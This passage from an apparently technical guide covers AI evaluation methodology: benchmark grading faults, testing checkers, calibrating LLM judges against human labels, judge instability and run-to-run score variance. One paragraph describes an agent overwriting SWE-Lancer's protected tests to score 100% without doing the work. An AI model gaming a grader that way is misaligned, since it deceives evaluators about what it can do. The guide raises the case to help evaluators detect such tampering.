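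*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the grading. τ-bench grades an episode only if the agent calls a tool that ends it or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a last message and exited without waiting for a reply. Unless it had already transferred the customer to a human, the grader never ran, and HAL stored the episode as a failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

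Liu replayed the saved actions from the ungraded episodes in the original environment and graded them with the benchmark's rule, without running any model again. The Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and the 13-point gap became a tie. Liu also replayed Generalist episodes that HAL had graded and got the same verdict as HAL in 84% of cases. Nearly all the mismatches were HAL passes that failed on replay, so 0.43 may be slightly too low.

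However, most of the gain came from tasks in which the right solution only reads the database. The rule passes any such episode that leaves the database unchanged, which is how the do-nothing agent passed. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist improved only from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu's correction treats the two scaffolds alike, unlike the leaderboard, but it can't make the underlying rule stricter. After the correction, the Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, though mostly by a few points.

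The saved records mixed the agent's actions with the grader's, which made them harder to replay. τ-bench runs the reference solution through the same environment to work out the right final state, and HAL had stored those steps as if the agent had taken them. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, but the record contained the complete reference solution.

HAL's maintainers reproduced the findings within five weeks. On the leaderboard, they now describe the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's, but they had not changed the scores by early November.

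### Testing the checker

Evaluators can find many of these faults before they test any model, by giving the checker outputs whose quality they already know. The easiest one to use is the reference solution, which should pass. If it fails, either the task or the checker is broken. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in its own checker for a set of software tasks, including 24 that caused false rejections and two that caused false acceptances. It found that running the reference was useful but limited, because it shows agreement only on the cases tested. For example, the official fix for pylint-4551 passes all of its tests, so running it would not reveal a fault in them.

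Running the checker on alternative correct solutions shows whether it demands unnecessary details. Ideally, people who have not seen the reference solution should write these alternatives. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' fix, and some of the 45 changed a different part of the program. Real runs can also provide evidence. If capable models fail a task in all of a hundred attempts, Anthropic considers a broken task the most likely explanation.

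An evaluator can test a check for false acceptance by giving it answers known to be wrong. A good way to make these is Abrich's method of editing a correct run by leaving out a step, changing one value or adding something nobody requested. The evaluator then has to confirm that the edit caused harm. Of the 39 repeated actions that AppWorld's tests accepted, 33 added nothing that its counters recorded, perhaps because the app ignored the repeat. The wrong answers should include near misses. One checker in the software tasks gave full marks for passing at least 90% of 13 cases, so a circuit design with a proven error in one case got full marks.

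An evaluator can test a grader at almost no cost by running one agent that does nothing and another that lists every possible answer. Any task that either agent passes needs a closer look. If the system under test can write to files, the evaluator should also try to tamper with the grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

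The results should include both how often a checker accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones, since a checker that rejects everything never accepts a wrong answer. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), which evaluates sets of software tests on 619 tasks, counts a set as successful on a task only if it reproduces the bug, rejects every known wrong patch and accepts every known correct one.

These trials might not have revealed the fault at HAL, because the rule worked whenever it ran. Liu therefore proposes that leaderboards publish the graded fraction, the share of episodes that reached the grader, beside each score. Readers who saw "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have known at once that almost half the episodes had not been graded. The evaluator needs to count ungraded episodes separately from failures and find out why they did not reach the grader.

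A checker that passes all these trials can still fail later if it depends on something outside the evaluator's control. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld had stopped working because the websites had changed. Some checks looked for page elements that no longer existed, and one leading agent's scores on those tasks were 28 points too low. Rerunning the reference solutions before each round of testing would catch most such failures.

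## Judgement by people and models, and how it is combined with checks

Code can count the words in a summary, but it can't check whether the summary covers the main point, whether an explanation is clear, or whether a legal argument is any good. To grade these qualities, an evaluator needs either a person or a judge, which is a language model that grades outputs against written criteria. Judges cost far less than people and can grade thousands of answers overnight.

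The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to decide deliberately whether to grade automatically, because automation tends to shift a test towards what a machine can score. Evaluators who automate should compare the grader's judgements with human ones on a representative sample. Calibration uses this comparison to estimate how often the grader errs in each direction, so that the evaluator can allow for the errors.

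### Collecting labels from people

Calibration starts with written criteria. Two strangers could probably agree on the answer to "Does the reply tell the customer when the refund will arrive?", but "Is the reply helpful?" leaves each grader to decide what counts as helpful. The criteria should also settle foreseeable borderline cases, such as a reply that gives a range of dates.

Several people then label the same sample of answers without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. The sample should come from the systems under test and resemble what the judge will grade. If a schema check removes malformed answers before the judge sees them, the sample should leave them out too.

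The next step is to measure how well the people agree. The percentage of answers they agree on can mislead, because two people who each mark a random 90% of answers as good will agree on about 82% of them. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for this chance agreement. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect and about 0 when it is no better than chance. Kappa compares two raters, while alpha works for any number and, on a rating scale, can treat a small difference between ratings as less of a disagreement than a large one.

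A decent overall agreement score can hide a lot of disagreement on individual items. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one of them, six people rated 400 commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to changes in code) from 0 to 4. Alpha was 0.69 for how well a message explained the reason for the change. But all six gave the same score to only 21% of the messages, and on half of the 400 messages the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

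Researchers usually compare a model judge with the median of the human ratings, which can make the judge look better than people. On the contested half of the messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. This comparison favours GPT-4 because the median of six ratings is less noisy than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, human agreement rose to 0.57, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

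Selecting only the contested items adds another bias, since these are the items on which those particular people happened to disagree. On contested summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. He and colleagues then put a person in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two raters disagreed. The person "beat" the other raters by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code, a larger lead than GPT-4-turbo had in the same test.

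Across all items, the best judges from the original studies scored below the human baseline on all three sets, though chance could explain the gap on one set. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did no better overall. He and colleagues gave these newer models prompts written for the older ones, which may have lowered their scores.

### Answers with more than one reasonable label

People sometimes disagree because the criteria allow more than one reasonable answer. A comment may be toxic if the writer meant it seriously but harmless if it was a joke between friends. When a careful rater has to choose "yes" or "no", the label does not show that the other answer was also reasonable.

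Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable. They prove that forced choices are not enough to work out the response sets unless the form has a separate option for each possible set. For example, an even split between "yes" and "no" could mean that half the raters are sure of each answer, or that all of them think both are reasonable and pick at random. Adding a "maybe" option, with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, removes the ambiguity.

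The choice of labels can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight judges on a toxicity task. Mistral Small ranked first when they used response sets and seventh when they used forced choices. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choices, but under response sets it was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small. The 30% figure assumes that the response sets are correct, so someone who thinks every comment has one right label has no reason to accept it. Still, the result shows that a judge can score badly merely because it settles ambiguous cases differently from the human raters.

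With response sets, the user decides how to treat ambiguous items. A children's website might remove comments that are only arguably toxic, while a political forum might keep them. An evaluator who doesn't know the intended use can report both scores. If 50 of 100 answers are clearly good and another 15 are arguably good, the score is between 50% and 65%, and more labels of the same kind will not narrow that range.

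### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Once the labels are settled, the evaluator can compare them with the judge's verdicts. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The evaluator should estimate both on labels that nobody used to improve the judge's prompt, because estimates made on labels the prompt was fitted to will be too favourable.

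Let *p* be the true share of good answers and *q* the share that the judge passes. The previous section's equation for a faulty deterministic check applies to a judge too, with sensitivity in place of 1 − *r* and specificity in place of 1 − *a*:

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*)(1 − specificity)

Solving it for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

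Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

Suppose systems A and B each produce 100 answers, and 10 from each fail a schema check. The judge grades the remaining 90 from each and passes 54 of A's and 27 of B's. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.8. For A, *q* is 54/90 = 0.6, so *p* is (0.6 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or about 0.571, which gives 51.4 good answers. For B, *q* is 0.3 and *p* is about 0.143, which gives 12.9 good answers. The correction widens the gap between the systems from 27 answers to 38.6.

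About 15 of B's 27 passes are bad answers. Like a faulty check, the judge shrinks the measured gap between a strong system and a weak one. The correction undoes this by dividing the measured gap by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.7 here.

The corrected score needs a wider margin of error than the raw one, partly because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues give its variance as approximately

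[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *p*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of answers the judge graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people labelled. The table applies the formula to system A. It treats the 90 answers as a sample of what A would write and leaves out the small adjustments that Lee and colleagues add for short tests.

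| How the evaluator reports A | Good answers out of 100, with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Raw judge score, ignoring its errors | 54 ± 9 |
| Corrected, with error rates known exactly | 51.4 ± 13.0 |
| Corrected, from 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers | 51.4 ± 14.4 |
| Corrected, from 20 good and 20 bad labelled answers | 51.4 ± 18.9 |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong value. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 answers and 200 labels, the raw score's interval almost never contained the true score, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

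Lee and colleagues also suggest dividing the labelling budget into two stages. The evaluator first labels about ten good and ten bad answers to get a rough idea of the judge's errors, then labels more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. For a weak system such as B, most of the extra labels should go to bad answers.

An evaluator with 200 human labels could also skip the judge and report the share of good answers among those 200. Lee and colleagues worked out when using the judge gives a more precise result from the same number of labels, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even when the system being evaluated is right half the time, which is the most favourable case for using the judge. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two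 replies, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons.

The same condition means that, with randomly chosen labels, the judge in the example would at best do as well as grading by people alone, and only for a system about as good as A. The judge would still save work if one set of labels could be used for many systems, because grading by people alone needs new labels for each system.

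### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled answers as on the answers under test. The share of good answers may differ between the two sets, which is useful when the labels come from another system. But if a new system writes more convincing wrong answers, the judge's specificity will fall and the old estimate of it will be too high.

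System B's corrected total depends heavily on the judge's specificity on B's answers. The total is 12.9 at a specificity of 0.8, but it would be 0 at 0.7 and 22.5 at 0.9.

The formula also becomes unstable when the judge is poor. Its denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes everything, which has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error in the other figures. The formula can return a negative share of good answers, through chance or because the error rates are wrong for that system.

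Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which the correction made a wrong conclusion worse. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than chance.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
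|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, using labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

With the shared correction, Gemma appeared to be well behind, and the interval was far from the true value. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful.

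PPI++ starts from the human labels for one system's answers and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = share of good answers among those labelled + λ × (judge's pass rate on the test answers − its pass rate on the labelled answers)

PPI++ chooses the weight λ to reduce the variance. With a poor judge, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels, without dividing by a small *J*. PPI++ needs representative labels for each system. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate is biased if the labelled answers are better or worse on average than the answers under test. In Fiedler's biology case, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

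Comparing *J* between systems gives some warning that a shared correction may mislead, and the biology figures gave a clear one. But the correction can still mislead when the *J* values are similar. On mathematics questions the two models were almost equal, and chance could explain the difference between their *J* values of 0.40 and 0.52, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends using separate labels for each system where possible, publishing the sensitivity, specificity and *J* with intervals, and making weaker claims when those figures look bad.

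### Combining judgement with checks

Most answers have some features that code can check and others that need judgement. An evaluator can combine the check results and judgements in three main ways. A gate requires an answer to pass the checks before its quality counts. A weighted sum adds points for each part. Separate reporting publishes the parts side by side. The table shows all three methods for systems A and B, using the corrected judge scores. The weighted sum gives 40% of the points for a valid schema and 60% for quality.

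| Method | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: valid and good, out of 100 | 51.4 | 12.9 | 38.6 |
| Weighted sum, out of 100 | 66.9 | 43.7 | 23.1 |
| Separate: valid answers | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| Separate: good answers among the valid ones | 57% | 14% | 43 points |

Using a check as a gate suits requirements that nothing else can make up for. If another program will read the output, an answer that breaks the schema is useless however well written it is. But if the check wrongly rejects a good answer, no later grader can reverse the decision. A gate is also too strict if a person will read the answer and can ignore a missing bracket.

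A weighted sum gives B 36 points for valid formatting, although about six in seven of its valid answers are bad. The weights can also decide the ranking. If a system C gives 100 valid answers but only 46 good ones, it scores 67.6 on the weighted sum and beats A, while under the gate A wins by 51.4 to 46. Weights make sense when the parts can compensate for each other, such as clarity and detail in an essay, but evaluators should choose them before they see the results.

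Separate reporting loses the least information. Readers can see that A and B follow the schema equally well and differ only in content. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose this approach for agents, with separate results for whether the agent used its tools correctly, completed the task and reached the right outcome. A reader who needs a single ranking still has to combine the results, so publishing a gated total along with its parts is sensible.

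Vaghasiya and colleagues also built Tool-Veritas, a benchmark that uses gates. Code first checks facts such as whether the agent created a file or updated a record. A judge then grades qualities such as whether the agent told the user clearly what it had done, but can't overturn a failed check. If a tool call fails, the agent gets a limited chance to repair it, and the benchmark records success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair.

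The benchmark's verdicts matched those of human experts in 401 of 420 cases, or 95.5%. In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed an agent that the experts would have passed. This is good evidence for the gates but little evidence about the judge, which changed the result in only two cases (agents passed the gates 348 times and the whole benchmark 346 times). Agreement on other benchmarks was between 69% and 90%, but their tasks were different, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the grading method.

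### Running the same judge again

Calibration measures a judge's average errors, but a judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Setting a model judge's temperature to zero does not prevent this on a shared server, for the reasons given earlier about hosted models.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the effect with four judges on three popular benchmarks. Each judge graded the same saved answers from ten models ten times, with its version fixed and its temperature at zero. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. On MT-Bench, it gives a score from 1 to 10. Each flip rate in the table is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison.

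| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Average score given, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed | 7.64 |

The changes were concentrated in a minority of cases. Gemini, the main judge in the study, changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

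Most of this variation averaged out in Gemini's rankings. No model moved from winning to losing against the older model overall, and the top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs. Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less stable. Its Arena-Hard top three contained different models in at least half of the pairs of runs, though the same model always came first.

Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 orderings that he expected to find, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge that tested them. He based his expectations mainly on companies' marketing and public leaderboards, so the failures do not overturn published results. Requiring every run to agree was also a strict standard. Ten of the 15 held when the majority of each judge's runs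 decided the winner.

One disagreement may reflect a judge's preference for its own answers. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. However, a length limit had cut off some answers, and the judges may have differed in how they treated the unfinished ones.

Claude Haiku's low flip rate does not show that its verdicts are right, since a judge that always preferred the longer answer would never flip.

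*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) examines a comparison of GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on 500 Arena-Hard prompts. GPT-4.1 judged each pair of stored answers twice, once in each order, and the average of the two judgements decided whether the prompt was a win, a tie or a loss. Rerunning the same judge changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, but the total score moved by only about a point, with 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in three runs. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

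Yorke's 21.2% is much higher than any flip rate in Ayyagari's table, although both studies used a version of Arena-Hard. This is probably partly because Yorke's two models were almost equal, which produces many close calls, while Ayyagari compared newer models with an old one. Each of Yorke's outcomes also combines two verdicts, and a change in either can change the outcome.

The judge's instructions also made a large difference. When Yorke asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict without any reasoning, and dropped some related instructions, only 5.6% of outcomes changed on a rerun. But 41.6% differed from the outcomes under the standard instructions, the total fell by about four points, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. An evaluator who chose instructions only for their repeatability would have got a noticeably different measurement.

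Whether unstable verdicts matter depends on how people use them. A total over 500 prompts can show which of two models is better if the gap is large enough. It is less useful on a crowded leaderboard, where GPT-4.1 mini would have come 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models across the three unchanged runs. Using individual verdicts as training data or as a reason to block a release is riskier still, since one in five might change the next day. Running the judge several times on close cases and averaging the results would reduce that variation, but not any consistent bias.

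### When the criteria change too

LiveMCPBench tests agents that choose among many online tools. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on the benchmark's 95 tasks with the default settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% (55 to 73 completed tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

These runs repeated both the agent's work and the grading. For the grading, one call to a language model listed the key points a successful answer should cover, and a second call graded the agent against that list. The list could therefore be stricter in one run than in another. The benchmark includes steps written by people, but uses them only if the model fails to produce a list.

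A score can vary because the outputs *y* differ or because the grader treats the same outputs differently. If *S* is the score, E stands for an average and Var for a variance, then:

Var(*S*) = Var(E[*S* | *y*]) + E[Var(*S* | *y*)]

The first term on the right is the variation from the system, and the second is the variation from the grader. Repeating everything 23 times estimates only the left side. To separate the two terms, an evaluator would save the outputs of several runs and grade each output many times. Doing this once with fixed criteria and once with rewritten criteria would also show how much variation the rewriting adds.

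The total variation, a standard deviation of 5.4 points, is larger than expected from independent results. If every task had the same 69.4% chance of success in every run, independently of the others, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and it should be lower still because real tasks differ in difficulty. The excess is small enough that chance could explain it, but something may also have affected many tasks at once, such as an online service that failed during some of the runs.

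Writing the criteria once, having a person check them and storing them with the item would remove one source of variation with little effort, but the criteria could still be wrong. Experts disagreed with 29 of 95 LiveMCPBench verdicts, and Vaghasiya and colleagues attribute some of the errors to judges that credited agents with work the agents had not done.

### When a judge is retired

A provider can withdraw a hosted judge model, just as it can withdraw a hosted system under test. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the provider withdrew the older one during the study.

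A replacement judge will probably grade differently even if it is better. Suppose a new judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9 replaces the one that graded systems A and B. On the same stored answers, it would pass about 53 for A instead of 54, and about 20 for B instead of 27. B would seem to have got much worse, although nobody had changed it. The corrected totals would still be 51.4 and 12.9 on average, because the correction allows for each judge's errors.

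Human labels are worth more in the long run than the judge, because an evaluator can reuse them to test a new one. As Fiedler points out, the evaluator can run the new judge on the answers that people have already labelled and estimate its error rates without paying for new labels. This requires keeping those answers in full, with each person's label and the criteria they used. If the evaluator has also stored the earlier systems' outputs, the new judge can grade them all again.

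In Ayyagari's study, average MT-Bench scores differed by almost two points out of ten depending on the judge, and without labels an evaluator can't tell from the scores alone which judge was closer to the truth. As judges on Arena-Hard, even two successive versions of Claude Sonnet ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of models in a different order.

Old labels lose some of their value. They measure how well a judge grades older systems' answers, and its error rates may differ on newer ones, as they did for Gemma and Qwen. If the labels are public, the new judge may also have seen them in training, which would make it look more accurate than it is. A small batch of fresh, private labels on current systems' answers would help reveal both problems. An evaluator can also keep a judge from being retired by choosing an open-weight model and saving its files, though it may grade less accurately than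 the best hosted models.

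## Scores as distributions over repeated runs

Even with a perfect grader, a system's score would change from run to run, because most systems get some items right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A published score is therefore one draw from a range of scores the same system could have got, and repeated runs show how wide that range is.

### From one item to a whole run

Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a system succeeds on item *i*. Each attempt scores 1 for success or 0 for failure, so the score has a mean of *pᵢ* and a variance of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*). The variance is zero if the system always succeeds or always fails, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *pᵢ* is 0.5.

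The score of a run is the average of its *N* item scores. If the attempts are independent, the variance of that score is *W*/*N*, where *W* is the within-item variance, the average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) over the items. Averaging *R* runs reduces the variance to *W*/(*NR*).

Suppose a system takes a test with 100 items. It always succeeds on 60 of them, half the time on 20 and never on the other 20. Its expected score is 0.70. Only the 20 uncertain items make the score vary, so *W*, the average variance per item, is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the standard deviation of a run's score is √(0.05/100), or 2.2 points.

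If each run of a system on a 100-item test gets 60 items right, plus one more for each head in 20 coin tosses, about 96% of runs score between 66% and 74%. Two runs of the unchanged system differ by four points or more about 27% of the time.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The uncertainty in a score depends on what the evaluator wants the score to measure. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues formally define benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on exactly the items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of similar items, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026).

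For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so the only uncertainty comes from the system's varying answers:

variance of the mean score = *W*/(*NR*)

For generalized accuracy, the items are themselves a sample. Another 100 items of the same kind might include 55 that the system always gets right, or 65. This adds a term for the between-item variance *B*, which is the variance of *pᵢ* from one item to another:

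variance of the mean score = *B*/*N* + *W*/(*NR*)

In the example, 60 items are 0.3 above the mean of 0.70, 20 are 0.2 below it and 20 are 0.7 below it. *B* is therefore 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.16. The table gives the standard error, which is the square root of the variance of the mean score.

| Runs of the 100 items | Standard error for benchmark accuracy | Standard error for generalized accuracy |
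|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Five runs more than halve the uncertainty about these 100 items, but they barely reduce the uncertainty about the wider population, because more runs do not reduce *B*/*N*. A single run of 400 items would reduce that uncertainty much more, to a standard error of 2.3 points.

Benchmark accuracy is the right measure for checking whether a provider has changed its model since last month. A company that wants to know how well a system will handle its customers' requests needs generalized accuracy. The formula for generalized accuracy assumes that the items are a random sample of the population, which is rarely true. If the test's authors chose unusually tricky requests, the score will be too low, and neither formula accounts for that error.

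*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls *W* the prediction variance and *B* the data variance.

### Estimating the two components

An evaluator with five runs of 100 items might treat them as 500 independent attempts. The usual formula for a proportion gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or about 2.0 points. This is twice the correct figure for benchmark accuracy and half the correct figure for generalized accuracy.

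The same error appears in real data. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs for each. For the typical model, intervals based on pooled attempts were 1.96 times too wide for scores on that fixed set of problems and 2.05 times too narrow for scores on new problems.

When every attempt either succeeds or fails, *W* + *B* equals the mean score times one minus the mean score. In the example, that is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A single run is therefore enough to estimate the standard error for generalized accuracy, which is √(0.21/100). An evaluator can't tell from one run how much of the 0.21 is *W* and how much is *B*, so estimating the standard error for benchmark accuracy takes at least two runs.

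Let *p̂ᵢ* be the share of the *R* attempts at item *i* that succeed. Zhou and colleagues use these estimates:

estimated *W* = average of *p̂ᵢ*(1 − *p̂ᵢ*) × *R*/(*R* − 1)

estimated *B* = variance of the *p̂ᵢ* − estimated *W*/*R*

The factor *R*/(*R* − 1) is needed because a few attempts understate how variable an item is. For example, an item that succeeds half the time will sometimes succeed twice in a row and look as if it always succeeds. The subtraction in the estimate of *B* removes differences between items that are due only to luck.

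Even infinitely many runs can reduce the variance for generalized accuracy by at most a factor of 1 + *W*/*B*. Zhou and colleagues found a median factor of 1.34, which narrows the interval by 14%. The largest narrowing for any model was 23%. Repetition had so little effect because, on average, about 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. Zhou and colleagues ran most models at a low temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would probably have made repetition more useful.

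Repeating runs can still be worthwhile if new items are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs is √(*W* × cost of an item/(*B* × cost of an attempt)). In the worked example, if writing and checking a new item costs as much as 80 attempts, the best number of runs is five.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about MMLU, where differences between items explained about 80% of the variance. As the budget grew, it was best to add items until none were left and then vary the prompt's wording. At larger budgets this roughly halved the error compared with using every item once with a single prompt.

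Some tests have far more uncertain items. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) evaluates agents that operate scientific simulation software. In four runs of one agent based on GPT-5.1, 59% of the 200 items were right at least once and wrong at least once. The standard deviation of the score between runs was 4.1 points. Even if all 200 items had been independent coin tosses, the expected standard deviation would be 3.5 points. Either something affected many items at once, or four runs were too few to estimate the standard deviation well.

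### One success in five, or five out of five

Pass@k and pass^k show what happens when someone uses a system repeatedly, which the average success rate does not. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. Both are averages over the items.

In the worked example, the 60 certain items contribute 0.6 to each measure. Each of the 20 uncertain items has a 1/32 chance of failing all five runs and the same chance of passing all five. So pass@5 is 0.6 + 0.2 × 31/32 = 0.794, and pass^5 is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1/32 = 0.606.

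Another system with the same average could behave very differently:

| System | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 items certain, 20 even, 20 impossible | 0.700 | 0.794 | 0.606 |
| 70% chance on every item | 0.700 | 0.998 | 0.168 |

Pass@5 matters when someone can try several times and recognise a success. A programmer with good tests can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes. A high pass@5 is of little use if nobody can tell which of the five answers is right. Pass@5 also matters for judging how dangerous a model is, since a malicious user who can retry may need only one success.

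Pass^5 matters when every attempt counts and nobody checks the results, such as when an agent issues refunds. A company would much prefer the system in the first row for this job.

To estimate these measures from *m* attempts at an item, of which *c* succeeded, an evaluator works out what would happen if *k* of the recorded attempts were drawn at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

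pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*m*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If six of ten attempts succeeded, pass^5 is C(6, 5)/C(10, 5) = 6/252, or 0.024. Raising the observed rate of 0.6 to the fifth power would give 0.078, but that method overestimates on average.

### 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents built from three open-weight models and two scaffolds, at temperature zero and at the temperature each model's developer recommends. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which gave 60,000 trajectories (each a record of everything the agent and its tools wrote during one attempt).

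Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is a better summary than the range, which tends to grow with more runs. Most published scores for coding agents come from a single run, so a reported improvement of two or three points may be due to chance alone.

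Setting the temperature to zero did not help; the scores still had standard deviations between 1.0 and 1.8 points. Arithmetic differences on the server can still change a word, and an agent then acts on the changed text. In one task, an agent had to change how Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, behaves in a loop. Two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one said it would search for the class and the other said it would check the source code, so they ran different search commands. The narrower search led to a patch in the wrong place, and the broader one led to a correct fix.

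Temperature zero also reduced the average score of DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding. In the simpler scaffold, it solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. An evaluator who chose zero for repeatability would have underrated the model and still got varying scores. For Devstral-2, a larger coding model, temperature made no clear difference.

In its own scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). A user who runs the agent five times benefits from the pass@5 rate only if they can pick out a correct patch.

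For this agent, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that *W* is roughly 0.11, about half of the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. In the LeetCode tests of single answers, *W* was typically about a quarter of the total variance, so repetition would help more with an agent like this one.

The stronger Devstral-2 had a narrower gap in the simpler scaffold, where it solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Bjarnason and colleagues did not test the leading proprietary models, so these figures may not apply to those models.

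### Mixed models and NIST AI 800-3

The formulas for *W* and *B* treat each system separately. A generalized linear mixed model analyses many systems together, on the assumption that each has an ability and each item has a difficulty. In a simple version, the probability *p* of success follows

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ability of the system − difficulty of the item

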